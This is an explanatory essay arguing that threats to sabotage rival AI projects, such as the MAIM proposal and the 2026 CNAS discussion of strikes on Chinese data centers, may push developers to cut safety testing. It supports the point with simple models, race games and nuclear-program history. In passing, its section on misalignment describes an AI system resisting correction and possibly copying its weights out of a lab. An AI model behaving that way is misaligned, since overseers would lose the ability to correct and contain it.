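# How Threats to Sabotage Rival AI Projects Affect Safety Work

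## The threat to sabotage an AI project and the argument that it backfires

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a sabotage threat is a state's readiness, whether declared or understood, to disrupt a rival's AI project by cyberattack, covert action or military force. A government might make such a threat because it fears that the rival will use a very capable system to dominate other countries, or that the rival will lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Discussions most often involve the United States and China, and either can be the targeted state, meaning the one whose project is under threat.

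Supporters see threats to sabotage a rival's AI project as a restraint on a dangerous race. The backfire argument is that these threats could weaken safety work, the testing and supervision meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. A state that expects an attack on its project may hurry, scatter its machines or move the work behind military secrecy, and any of these could make a catastrophic accident more likely. If the effect is large enough, the threat increases the danger from AI that it was meant to reduce.

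### Deterrence, compellence and chance

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep an opponent from doing something. Compellence, a word that the American economist Thomas Schelling introduced in the 1960s, is coercion to make an opponent act or stop something already under way. A state that deters can say what it won't accept and wait, while a state that compels has to set a deadline, and its opponent has to back down publicly, which governments hate to do. Either kind of threat also needs assurance, an implied promise to hold back if the target complies, because a government that expects the threat to be carried out whatever it does gains nothing by complying.

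Threats against AI projects don't fit neatly into either deterrence or compellence, because developers in both the United States and China are already building ever stronger systems. Beijing can therefore see a warning as compellence ("stop what you are doing") when Washington sees it as deterrence ("do not cross this line"), and Washington can see a Chinese warning the same way.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, and is made before that rival poses an immediate danger. The usual example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Iraq had no nuclear bomb, and Israel acted on a forecast that it would get one. A strike on an unfinished AI system would also be preventive and based on a forecast.

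A familiar weakness of threats of very large harm is that carrying them out would also hurt the threatener. Schelling's answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) was the "threat that leaves something to chance", which raises the risk of a disaster that the threatener does not fully control.

Suppose, for example, that defiance is worth 5 units to the target, getting its way is worth 10 to the threatener, and each would lose 100 in a war. A threat of certain war is hard to believe, because the target knows that once it has defied the threat, the threatener would have to lose 100 to protect something worth 10. Now suppose the threatener takes a step that carries a 7 percent chance of war, so each side's expected loss is 7. The step is worth taking for the threatener because 7 is less than the 10 it has at stake. The target does better to give way because 7 is more than the 5 it gains by defiance.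 With these numbers, any risk between 5 and 10 percent would work.

The chance has to be real, however. If the threatener could always call things off at the last moment, it would, and the target would wait for that. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the drop, where anyone standing on it risks slipping, rather than a sharp edge where one chooses whether to jump. In practice, the slip might come from a misread warning, a commander who acts without orders, or a reprisal that goes further than anybody planned.

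Much of the force of a sabotage threat comes from this kind of chance. Few people would believe a government that threatened all-out war over a data center (a building full of the computers that run AI). A threat of a cyber operation that would probably disable some machines, and might lead to something worse, is easier to believe.

The kind of threat Schelling described exposes both sides to a shared risk that is supposed to end once the target gives way. According to the backfire argument, the threat also creates a second risk, that people in the target's own laboratories, working under pressure, will build something they cannot control. Neither government sets the size of this second risk, and the threatener may not know it exists. Withdrawing the threat would not make up for the tests the target has already skipped.

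### What an attack would hit, and what safety work protects

Two terms for future AI recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain.

Developers train a large AI model on many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. The weights are worth stealing because anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model, and copying the file takes little work compared with training the model. An attacker who wrecks a data center destroys chips and interrupts training, but does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

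Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can arise because developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding good results in training, and the model may learn something that merely coincided with those results. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system but could become a loss of control in one able to resist correction. A system strong enough to overpower a foreign military would also endanger the state that built it.

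Automated AI research means AI systems designing their successors with little human involvement. It matters here mainly because a lead of a few months could become a very large one if each generation of models builds the next one faster. A rival that believes this may think it has only a short time to act. Automation also leaves fewer people able to notice when something has gone wrong.

Safety work covers testing, oversight, alignment research (work on making a system's aims match the intended ones) and staged release, in which a developer gives a few users access to a new model before everyone else. All of it takes staff and computing power that could have gone into a stronger model, and much of it takes calendar time. Even careful work leaves some chance of catastrophic failure. The backfire argument is about this remaining accident risk, written *a*.

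### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal to rely on sabotage threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They named MAIM after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side strikes first because the other could still destroy it in return.

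Their reasoning starts from a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes. A state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and every state's security if it loses control. Rivals have cause for alarm in both cases, so the authors expect them to threaten or carry out sabotage to stop the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to possible military strikes on data centers. MAIM would deter a bid by one state for AI dominance, and the authors think the threat alone might be enough.

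Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also make a stronger claim, that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They argue that an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage, so rivals have the option whether or not anyone has announced a policy. A reader's comment under the newsletter credits the journalist Robert Wright with the objection that, on current projections, a rational adversary of the United States should be sabotaging American projects by now, or should have started a year ago. The reader asks why no such campaign is apparent. Covert sabotage might not become public, so the lack of a visible campaign does not refute the claim. But the claim still rests on what states could do, with little evidence of what they have done.

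The nuclear analogy is imperfect because sabotage under MAIM would stop a rival from finishing its AI system, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened. A government that carried on despite the threat would therefore face the greatest risk of sabotage in the last months before completion, when the most important safety tests would also take place.

The regime's proponents know it could be unstable. According to the newsletter, they think it needs clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centers built away from cities so that an attack is less likely to grow into a wider war. They also want states to guard model weights like classified intelligence. It may be possible to guard weights that closely while being open about infrastructure, but the two goals are in tension. Analysts disagree about the merits of the scheme and about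 how far a project would have to go before it counted as a bid for dominance.

### An option that people now discuss in public

In March 2025 MAIM could still seem hypothetical, but events and the views of other analysts have since moved closer to it. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data center facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes cut power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Iranian state media said Iran attacked the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence operations. The episode shows that a state will attack data centers and can damage them with drones. It supports only part of the MAIM picture, because Iran was hitting an enemy's infrastructure in wartime and there is no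 sign that it meant to hold back a future AI system.

Two papers from RAND, an American policy research institute, address the strategy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory to model the race between the United States and China. The first version of the model is a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperation. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth in Root's game, yet the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Players who meet only once have no future dealings to protect, so this result is easier to reach in the game than between two states that have to keep dealing with each other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,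 would rather make the American AI ecosystem resilient, which they hope would deter AI-fueled conflict without disrupting American progress.

The most widely noticed statement came in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to government, published on August 27. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the paper, is deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific program and served on the national security staff under President Obama. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks what Washington and Beijing would then face.

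None of the nine recommendations calls for an attack, although much of the press coverage was about bombing. One is for the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others are to keep American resources and technology out of Chinese AI development, track the inputs to AGI, and open diplomatic channels with allies and with China in which AGI is on the agenda.

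The discussion behind this list includes more extreme options. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages in which Stokes considers what a "laggard state" could do about a leader. It could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and he thinks such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (观察者网, 2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha, reports that his options also include military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before China has one. At an online event on September 3, he urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

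Stokes warns that strikes could pull the two countries into a general war. According to the French summary *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he rates them as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to such a war. He also lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among five ways AGI could shift power between the two states. Two of his other cautions weaken the case for prevention, though he does not present them that way in his summary. AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth and military strength, so preventing it may not be worth a war. Its arrival might also be neither a distinct event nor an observable one, so a government might not know when to strike.

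Criticism followed within days. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it the height of recklessness to hit data centers because of what they might or might not do in the future. He was objecting to the reliance on a forecast, which is the weak point of any preventive attack.

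Guancha conceded that a think-tank report is not a decision of the American government, but held that openly discussing such strikes still poisons the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in Shanghai interviewed in 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), objected to the comparison with nuclear arms. Peng argued that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, would be the foundation of almost all future technology, much as the internet is today. If Chinese leaders agree, they would be less willing to comply with a demand to stop, because they would be giving up far more than a weapons program.

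The harshest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* with a large online following. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) wrote as a private citizen and said that officials on neither side discuss such scenarios publicly. He argued that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets on American soil. He also called for China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible, sooner than the Pentagon's forecast of 2030. He insisted that the purpose is to keep the peace by making Stokes's idea unthinkable.

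Hu responds to a sabotage threat with a counter-threat. He does not ask Chinese laboratories to speed up, spread out or go underground, which are the responses in the backfire argument. One retired commentator is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but his reply shows that a targeted state has other options. A strong enough counter-threat might even make people in its laboratories feel safer.

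President Trump and President Xi had also discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026. In early September, the two governments were preparing their first formal bilateral talks on AI safety, according to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the dispute.

### The backfire argument in four premises

The argument that sabotage threats backfire applies only if the threatened state carries on with its AI project, because a state that gives up the project won't rush it.

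1. The threat makes delay costly. Every additional month before the system is finished is another month in which an attack could destroy or cripple it.
2. The targeted state answers with speed, dispersal or secrecy. It hurries to finish, spreads its computers and copies of the weights over many sites, or hides the work under military control.
3. These answers reduce safety work, or make it less effective.
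4. The accident risk added in this way exceeds the risk that deterrence removes.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the last can still favor the threat despite its known side effect.

Whether delay becomes harmful to a developer depends partly on the attack risk per month and how it changes as the project advances. This risk, written *h*, is the chance that a project not yet attacked will be attacked in the next month. Mathematical models can show how a developer should weigh a month of testing against a month of exposure, but estimating *h* requires evidence about what rivals can do, what they say they will do, and whether the targeted government believes them. Open planning of the kind Stokes recommends could raise Chinese leaders' estimate of *h*, whatever Washington intends.

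The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence of how targeted states respond. Several governments have built these weapons, or tried to, while expecting an attack on their facilities, and their choices about pace, protection and concealment are partly on record. The analogy is loose, because an AI model's weights are much easier to copy than a reactor. What governments and AI companies are doing now is also evidence, such as where they put data centers and how they guard them.

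Showing that those responses weaken safety work requires evidence from inside organizations. Accidents in secret weapons programs show how haste and secrecy affected earlier dangerous technologies, and the recent behavior of AI developers shows which checks they drop when a deadline is close. Of the three responses, speed would leave less time for testing, dispersal would create more sites to supervise, and secrecy would keep out outsiders who might have spotted a fault. Some protective measures may also help safety, since a laboratory that makes its weights hard to steal may make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself out.

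The last premise compares the accident risk that the threat adds in the targeted state with the risk that deterrence removes elsewhere, and nobody has measured either. Suppose, for illustration, that the threat raises the targeted state's remaining accident risk from 4 percent to 7 percent. The threat then does harm on balance if deterrence removes 2 percentage points of risk elsewhere, by discouraging reckless projects or preventing a bid for domination, but helps if deterrence removes 5. The evidence here consists of forecasts, formal models and judgments about how often deterrence works. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* estimates one input, the length of the delay an attack would cause. In its quantitative model, even extensive attacks on computing power delay a country's progress toward superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and nationalizing the surviving computers could offset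 much of the loss. The value of that delay depends on whether the targeted state would use it for safety work or for rebuilding in a hurry.

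## How a standing risk of attack shortens the time spent on safety

A small model with invented numbers illustrates when a sabotage threat makes delay harmful to a project and how much the threat could reduce safety work. The model does not describe any real project.

### A month of testing against a month of exposure

A developer builds an AI system for *b* months and then does *s* months of safety work before using it. A rival may attack at any point in that time. The attack risk per month, *h*, stays the same whatever the developer does about safety, and an attack ends the project. The chance of getting through all *b* + *s* months without an attack is

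e^(−h(b + s)),

where e is the constant 2.718. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, does the same sum for an AI catastrophe: a danger of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, comes to about 11 percent.

Safety work lowers the remaining accident risk *a*. This risk is a0 when building ends, and after *s* months of safety work it has fallen to

a = a0 × e^(−ks).

The number *k* is the productivity of safety work. If *k* is 0.2, each month removes about 18 percent of the risk that is left, and the early months help most. The developer gains 1 if it finishes and no accident follows, and 0 otherwise, so it picks the *s* that makes this as large as possible:

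e^(−h(b + s)) × (1 − a).

One more month of testing lowers the accident risk at a rate of k × a. It also exposes the project to another month of possible attack. What an attack would destroy is a system with a 1 − a chance of working, which makes the expected loss h × (1 − a). Testing is worth continuing while the gain exceeds the loss, and the developer stops when the two are equal. Solving k × a = h × (1 − a) gives the accident risk it chooses to accept:

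a∗ = h / (h + k).

The formula applies only when a0 is larger than a∗. If a0 is smaller, the developer does no safety work. The formula leaves out building time because that time has already passed when the developer decides how long to test.

In this example, the accident risk is 50 percent without safety work (a0 = 0.5), and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate of 0.2 a month (k = 0.2). If the risk of attack is 0.01 a month, the developer does about 11.8 months of safety work and accepts a 4.8 percent accident risk. If the risk of attack is 0.05 a month, it does 4.6 months and accepts a 20 percent accident risk. At 0.2 a month, it does no safety work and accepts the full 50 percent accident risk.

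The developer in the second case is not being careless by its own lights. If it kept to the longer plan at an attack risk of 0.05, it would have a 44 percent chance of losing the project during testing, and its chance of finishing safely, counted from the end of building, would be 53 percent. The shorter plan raises that chance to 64 percent, even though it leaves everyone else with a more dangerous system whenever the project does finish. (Attacks also stop some projects from finishing, so the total risk of catastrophe is a separate calculation.)

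The threat's effect depends heavily on *k*, and Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of danger. The nearest published figure, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is 0.086 a month for a laboratory that gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety. Gan fitted it to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With all its computing power on safety, the same laboratory would halve the danger every 2.9 months, equivalent to a *k* of about 0.24. The invented 0.2 would therefore suit a developer that has stopped building and devoted nearly everything to safety. The comparison is rough because Gan's figure applies to a danger present throughout development, while the *k* here applies to a single risk at the end.

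If safety work reduces accident risk at a rate of 0.086 per month, raising the monthly attack risk from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the time spent on safety from 18.2 months to 3.6 and raises the accepted accident risk from 10 to 37 percent. A threat does more damage when safety research is slow, because each month spent exposed to attack reduces the accident risk by less.

So far an accident has been no worse for the developer than an attack, and few governments would see it that way. Suppose an attack still leaves the developer with 0, but an accident costs it *L*, on a scale where success is worth 1. The quantity to maximize becomes e^(−h(b + s)) × (1 − (1 + L)a), and the accepted risk becomes

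a∗ = h / ((1 + L)(h + k)).

That is the earlier answer divided by 1 + L. With L = 4, the accepted accident risk falls from 20 percent to 4 percent when the attack risk is 0.05, and from 4.8 percent to about 1 percent when it is 0.01. Fear of accidents adds eight months of safety work at either level of attack risk, but raising the attack risk from 0.01 to 0.05 still removes 7.2 months and makes the accepted accident risk about four times as large.

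### When finishing brings no safety, or an attack is only a setback

Both of these results assume that the danger of attack ends when the project is finished. Suppose instead that a rival may keep attacking after completion, with a lower monthly risk h1, and that success means still having the system at some fixed later date. Finishing a month sooner then lowers the risk for that month from *h* to h1. Only this difference gives a reason to hurry, so h − h1 replaces *h* in the formula.

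If completion lowers the attack risk only from 0.05 to 0.04, the developer tests for 11.8 months, the same as if the risk were 0.01 and ended at completion. The threat gives the developer no reason to hurry if completion doesn't change the risk, and a reason to wait if a finished system is a more tempting target.

A state might, however, collect benefits from its system month by month until an attack comes, rather than needing the system intact on a particular date. A short expected life is then a reason to start collecting early. If the attack risk never changes, the incentive to hurry returns in full, with the same a∗ as at the beginning. This argument depends on whether a few months of use are worth having. They probably are if the system can earn money or design weapons quickly, and less so if the state wants a lasting position of strength.

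In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND analyst doubts that threats of attack would stop AI progress, especially where one side can race to superintelligence first. This reasoning holds only if being first changes the situation. The essay also argues that, without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, which suggests that *h* is small. But the developer responds to its government's estimate of *h*, which could be well above the true value.

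The other doubtful assumption is that an attack ends the project. If each attack instead leaves the project with a fraction *r* of its value, then h × (1 − r) replaces *h*. If the attack risk is 0.05 and four-fifths of the value survives each attack, the result is again 11.8 months of safety work. Extensive attacks are estimated to cause a delay of one to five years, which suggests it is more realistic to assume that attacks set a project back than that they end it. But when a rival is a few months behind, a year's delay may be as bad as the end of the project.

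In Gan's model, safety research continues during a pause in capability research. Similarly, a developer could continue safety research while repairing the damage from an attack, provided its staff and model weights survived. But if the threatened attack would leave safety work unharmed, it may be too mild to deter anyone.

### Race pressure and threat pressure

Even without an attack, a developer can lose its prize if a rival finishes first, which has a monthly chance of *g*. If coming second is worth nothing, this loss has the same effect in the formula as an attack, so *h* + *g* replaces *h*.

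| Monthly chance that a rival finishes first | Attack risk per month | Months of safety work | Accident risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 11.8 | 4.8% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 4.6 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 33% |

*Invented figures, with k = 0.2, a0 = 0.5 and L = 0.*

An outsider who sees only that a developer tests for 4.6 months cannot tell whether it fears an attack or a competitor. This makes it very hard to find evidence of the backfire effect, because American and Chinese developers are already in a race. The race may also have already eliminated most of the safety work that a threat could eliminate. Raising the attack risk from 0.01 to 0.05 removes 7.2 months of safety work without a race, but only 1.8 months with one.

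An agreement to slow down would lower *g*, the chance of being overtaken, and a promise not to attack would lower *h*, the risk of attack. A threat might also lower *g* if it makes the rival go slower. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes roughly this view, arguing that mutual deterrence would slow AI development on both sides. In the model, a mutual threat leaves more time for safety if it lowers *g* by more than it raises *h*. Suppose it raises *h* by 0.02 and cuts *g* from 0.05 to 0.02. The combined pressure then falls from 0.05 to 0.04, and safety work rises from 4.6 months to 5.5.

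That outcome requires a threat that works on both countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario called "Threat of Sabotage" in which AI development stays slow in this way, but only while states can monitor and disrupt each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. If one side's projects become hard to monitor or disrupt, its rival still risks attack but no longer benefits from a slower competitor.

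Race pressure and threat pressure also differ in what happens to the loser. A developer whose project is destroyed no longer has to worry about an accident with its own system. A developer that comes second has to live with whatever the winner built. If the winner's system has an accident risk *w*, the accepted risk under race pressure alone is

a∗ = g(1 + Lw) / ((1 + L)(g + k)).

With L = 4, g = 0.05 and a winner whose system carries a 20 percent accident risk, the developer accepts a 7.2 percent risk and tests for 9.7 months. An attack risk of the same size would lead it to accept 4 percent and test for 12.6 months. A developer's own fear of accidents holds it back less when the rival looks more dangerous. The gap narrows if the attacker goes on to finish its own system, because the developer whose project it wrecked would then be exposed to the risk from that system too.

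Gan treats a rival as a fixed deadline rather than a risk that is present every month. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows roughly a year of delay. A sabotage threat can set a deadline, as an ultimatum does, or create a risk of attack every month, as Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" does.

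The monthly risk of attack is much worse for safety than a known attack date. A developer that knows an attack will come ten months after building ends can test for almost all of that time and finish with an accident risk of about 7 percent. If the attack could come at any time, after an average wait of ten months, the developer tests for two months and accepts a 33 percent risk. The uncertainty that makes Schelling's kind of threat believable also pushes the developer to hurry.

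All of this assumes that developers weigh risks calmly, and people under competitive pressure may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them forward a step and a half and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

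Participants facing a limit of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the results need to be replicated.

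If real developers behave like this, the smooth trade-off in the formula overstates how much the size of an accident risk matters to them, and a rival's conduct may matter more. Participants in the experiment could not attack each other, so it is evidence only about race pressure. A threat of attack might frighten people into hurrying, as falling behind does, or it might make them angry or more careful.

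### Published models of the race

The formal study of this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works equals the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

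In the model, when skill and safety count about equally and two teams are at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any team's skill, including its own. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams know both their skill levels exactly, the chance rises to 67 percent, because a leader with a close follower cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for mutual sabotage threats, which require each side to see how far the other has progressed. However, the model does not include attacks, so it does not show whether the deterrent value of that knowledge outweighs the added haste.

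In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote about companies instead of states. They describe a game in which each company either cooperates, by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, or does not. A company cooperates if it expects to do better that way, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, gain a lot from mutual cooperation, lose little if the other side cheats, gain little by cheating, and all lose a lot if everyone cheats. Companies in other industries are also tempted to underinvest in safety, but they think liability, regulation and customers have done more to restrain those companies than AI companies.

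Their game has no attacks either, but a threat of sabotage would change its incentives. A threat aimed only at whoever races ahead would reduce the reward for cheating, which would help cooperation. A threat to everyone would leave a careful developer worse off when its rival cheats, because careful work takes longer and so is exposed to attack for longer. It would also damage trust, and Askell and colleagues warn that when one side loses trust, the other has good reason to trust less too. They add that AI development may be an endless contest to stay ahead, in which case a developer could not escape the danger by finishing.

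*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. As in the illustration above, the chance of an accident falls exponentially with time spent on safety research. The leader pays an investment cost *I* and takes the prize *V* if the system is safe. If it is not, both states suffer the same ruin, *D*, so *D* cancels when each compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything, a state prefers to deploy first once *V* exceeds I/p, where *p* is the chance that the system is safe. But deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

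With an investment of 1, an 80 percent chance of safety and a ruin of 10, those thresholds are 1.25 and 3.75. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling the ruin to 20 widens the region by raising the upper threshold to 6.25 without changing the lower one.

The size of the disaster cancels out in Tan's comparison because if one state waits, its rival deploys with the same chance of disaster. If both states might hold back, the size matters again. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states choosing between racing, at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Racing is the only stable outcome when the two are close and the prize outweighs the danger. As the cost of losing control rises, a mutual pause also becomes stable, and eventually each state prefers to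 pause whatever the other does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Both firms race when the shared danger is low, but when it is high, restraint is the only outcome among the equilibria the paper studies.

In these five models, no player can attack another's project. Tan discusses a first strike only to contrast AI with a nuclear standoff, where waiting keeps the peace, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes states more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh mention that others have proposed threatening to destroy data centers. Root's RAND game does let players sabotage each other's projects, and its main result concerns whether states would do so.

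Other papers tend to treat attack as a possible result of a race. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask what would make a preventive war over AGI more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue without a formal model that racing both raises the risk of war and encourages a race to the bottom on safety. The backfire argument reverses the causal order, with the prospect of attack leading to the neglect of safety, and a race model cannot substitute for it.

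In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger comes from developing the technology, so firms that stop developing are safe and keep the profits from what they have already built. A developer under threat of sabotage remains in danger when it stops building in order to test, because its rival can still attack its data centers. Slowing down would make it safer only if the rival took the slowdown as compliance and didn't attack.

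## Racing to become too strong or too well protected to attack

A developer that doubts its rival will hold back can race to invulnerability, the point at which an attack would no longer work or would be too dangerous to try. One way is to finish the system before the attack comes and rely on it for protection, but this leaves less time for testing. The other is hardening, or guarding the project's networks, staff and buildings so well that an attack would probably fail. Hardening also takes time and money, but once it is done, the risk of attack each month is lower and the developer can test for longer.

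Either way, the state is trying to get through a window of vulnerability, the period when a rival can see the project and has reason to fear it but can still stop it. Iraq's Osirak reactor was in such a window in June 1981, when Israel bombed it before it started running. The Israeli government later said that attacking a running reactor would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was probably only months from having a reactor that Israel would have been much more reluctant to bomb.

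Iran spent far longer in the window. It had a threshold capability, meaning that it could make a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but had not made one. This did not deter major Israeli and American attacks, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that greater nuclear capability was associated with less security for Iran from 2023 to 2025. The evidence is limited because it covers only two years in one country, and Israel was also fighting Iran's allies at the time. But the finding is consistent with Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which examined strikes and near-strikes between 1941 and 2000. It found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, and that the prospect of retaliation did not deter them. An unfinished program can therefore become more likely to be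 attacked as it advances.

### What nuclear programs did under attack

Iraq is the case people on both sides cite most often. Its nuclear program was attacked even before the Israeli raid of 1981. Israeli agents blew up reactor parts in France in April 1979, and Iranian jets hit the nuclear complex near Baghdad in September 1980. Neither attack led Iraq to rush its program. An article from the Arms Control Association describes the program on the eve of the Israeli raid as in "drift", without adequate organization or steady political direction.

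The raid changed this. Saddam Hussein had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, in 1979. After the raid he brought Jafar back to work on a secret weapons program, telling him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter does not date either pair of figures, and the larger pair probably describes the program near its peak. Even so, the growth is striking for a country fighting a long war with Iran.

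Iraq also hid and protected its program more carefully. It stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which banned it from building nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was destroyed while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught Iraqi engineers to disguise and scatter their plants, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repairs.

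The pace is harder to judge. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. A reactor produces plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which usually means spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge. Jafar expected to have material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

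The main dispute is whether Iraq would have built a bomb sooner with the reactor. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, holds that the switch to uranium caused a critical delay. Reiter replies that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. Contemporary estimates of its output ran from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5. French technicians were also in the building every day and would probably have noticed any diversion, after which France could have cut off the fuel. If Reiter is right, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to give Iraq a bomb and gave Saddam a reason to look for a better way to build one. Within ten weeks, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a weapon, in an assessment quoted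 in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

So the raid greatly increased Iraq's effort, but it isn't clear that it sped up the work. Iraq came closest to racing for a bomb after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. As an American-led coalition gathered against him, Saddam ordered a crash program to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that was subject to international inspection. The war began in January 1991, before the scientists could finish.

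China is a better test of threats alone, because nobody attacked it. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to show that the Kennedy administration seriously considered stopping the Chinese program by force and sounded out Moscow about helping. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964. That month, according to Chinese accounts published later, leaders in Beijing debated whether to test their first bomb soon or wait until they had built backup plants deep in the interior. Mao Zedong chose to test soon, arguing that the bomb's purpose was to frighten people. China exploded it on October 16 and kept building the inland plants.

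China's leaders faced almost exactly this choice between finishing the bomb and protecting the program from attack, and they put finishing first. However, the threat of attack affected only the last step. The program's earlier pace owed more to the Soviet Union's withdrawal of its experts in 1960, and no figures show that fear of attack changed the program's staff or budget. The test also did not make China safe immediately. Five years later, in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites.

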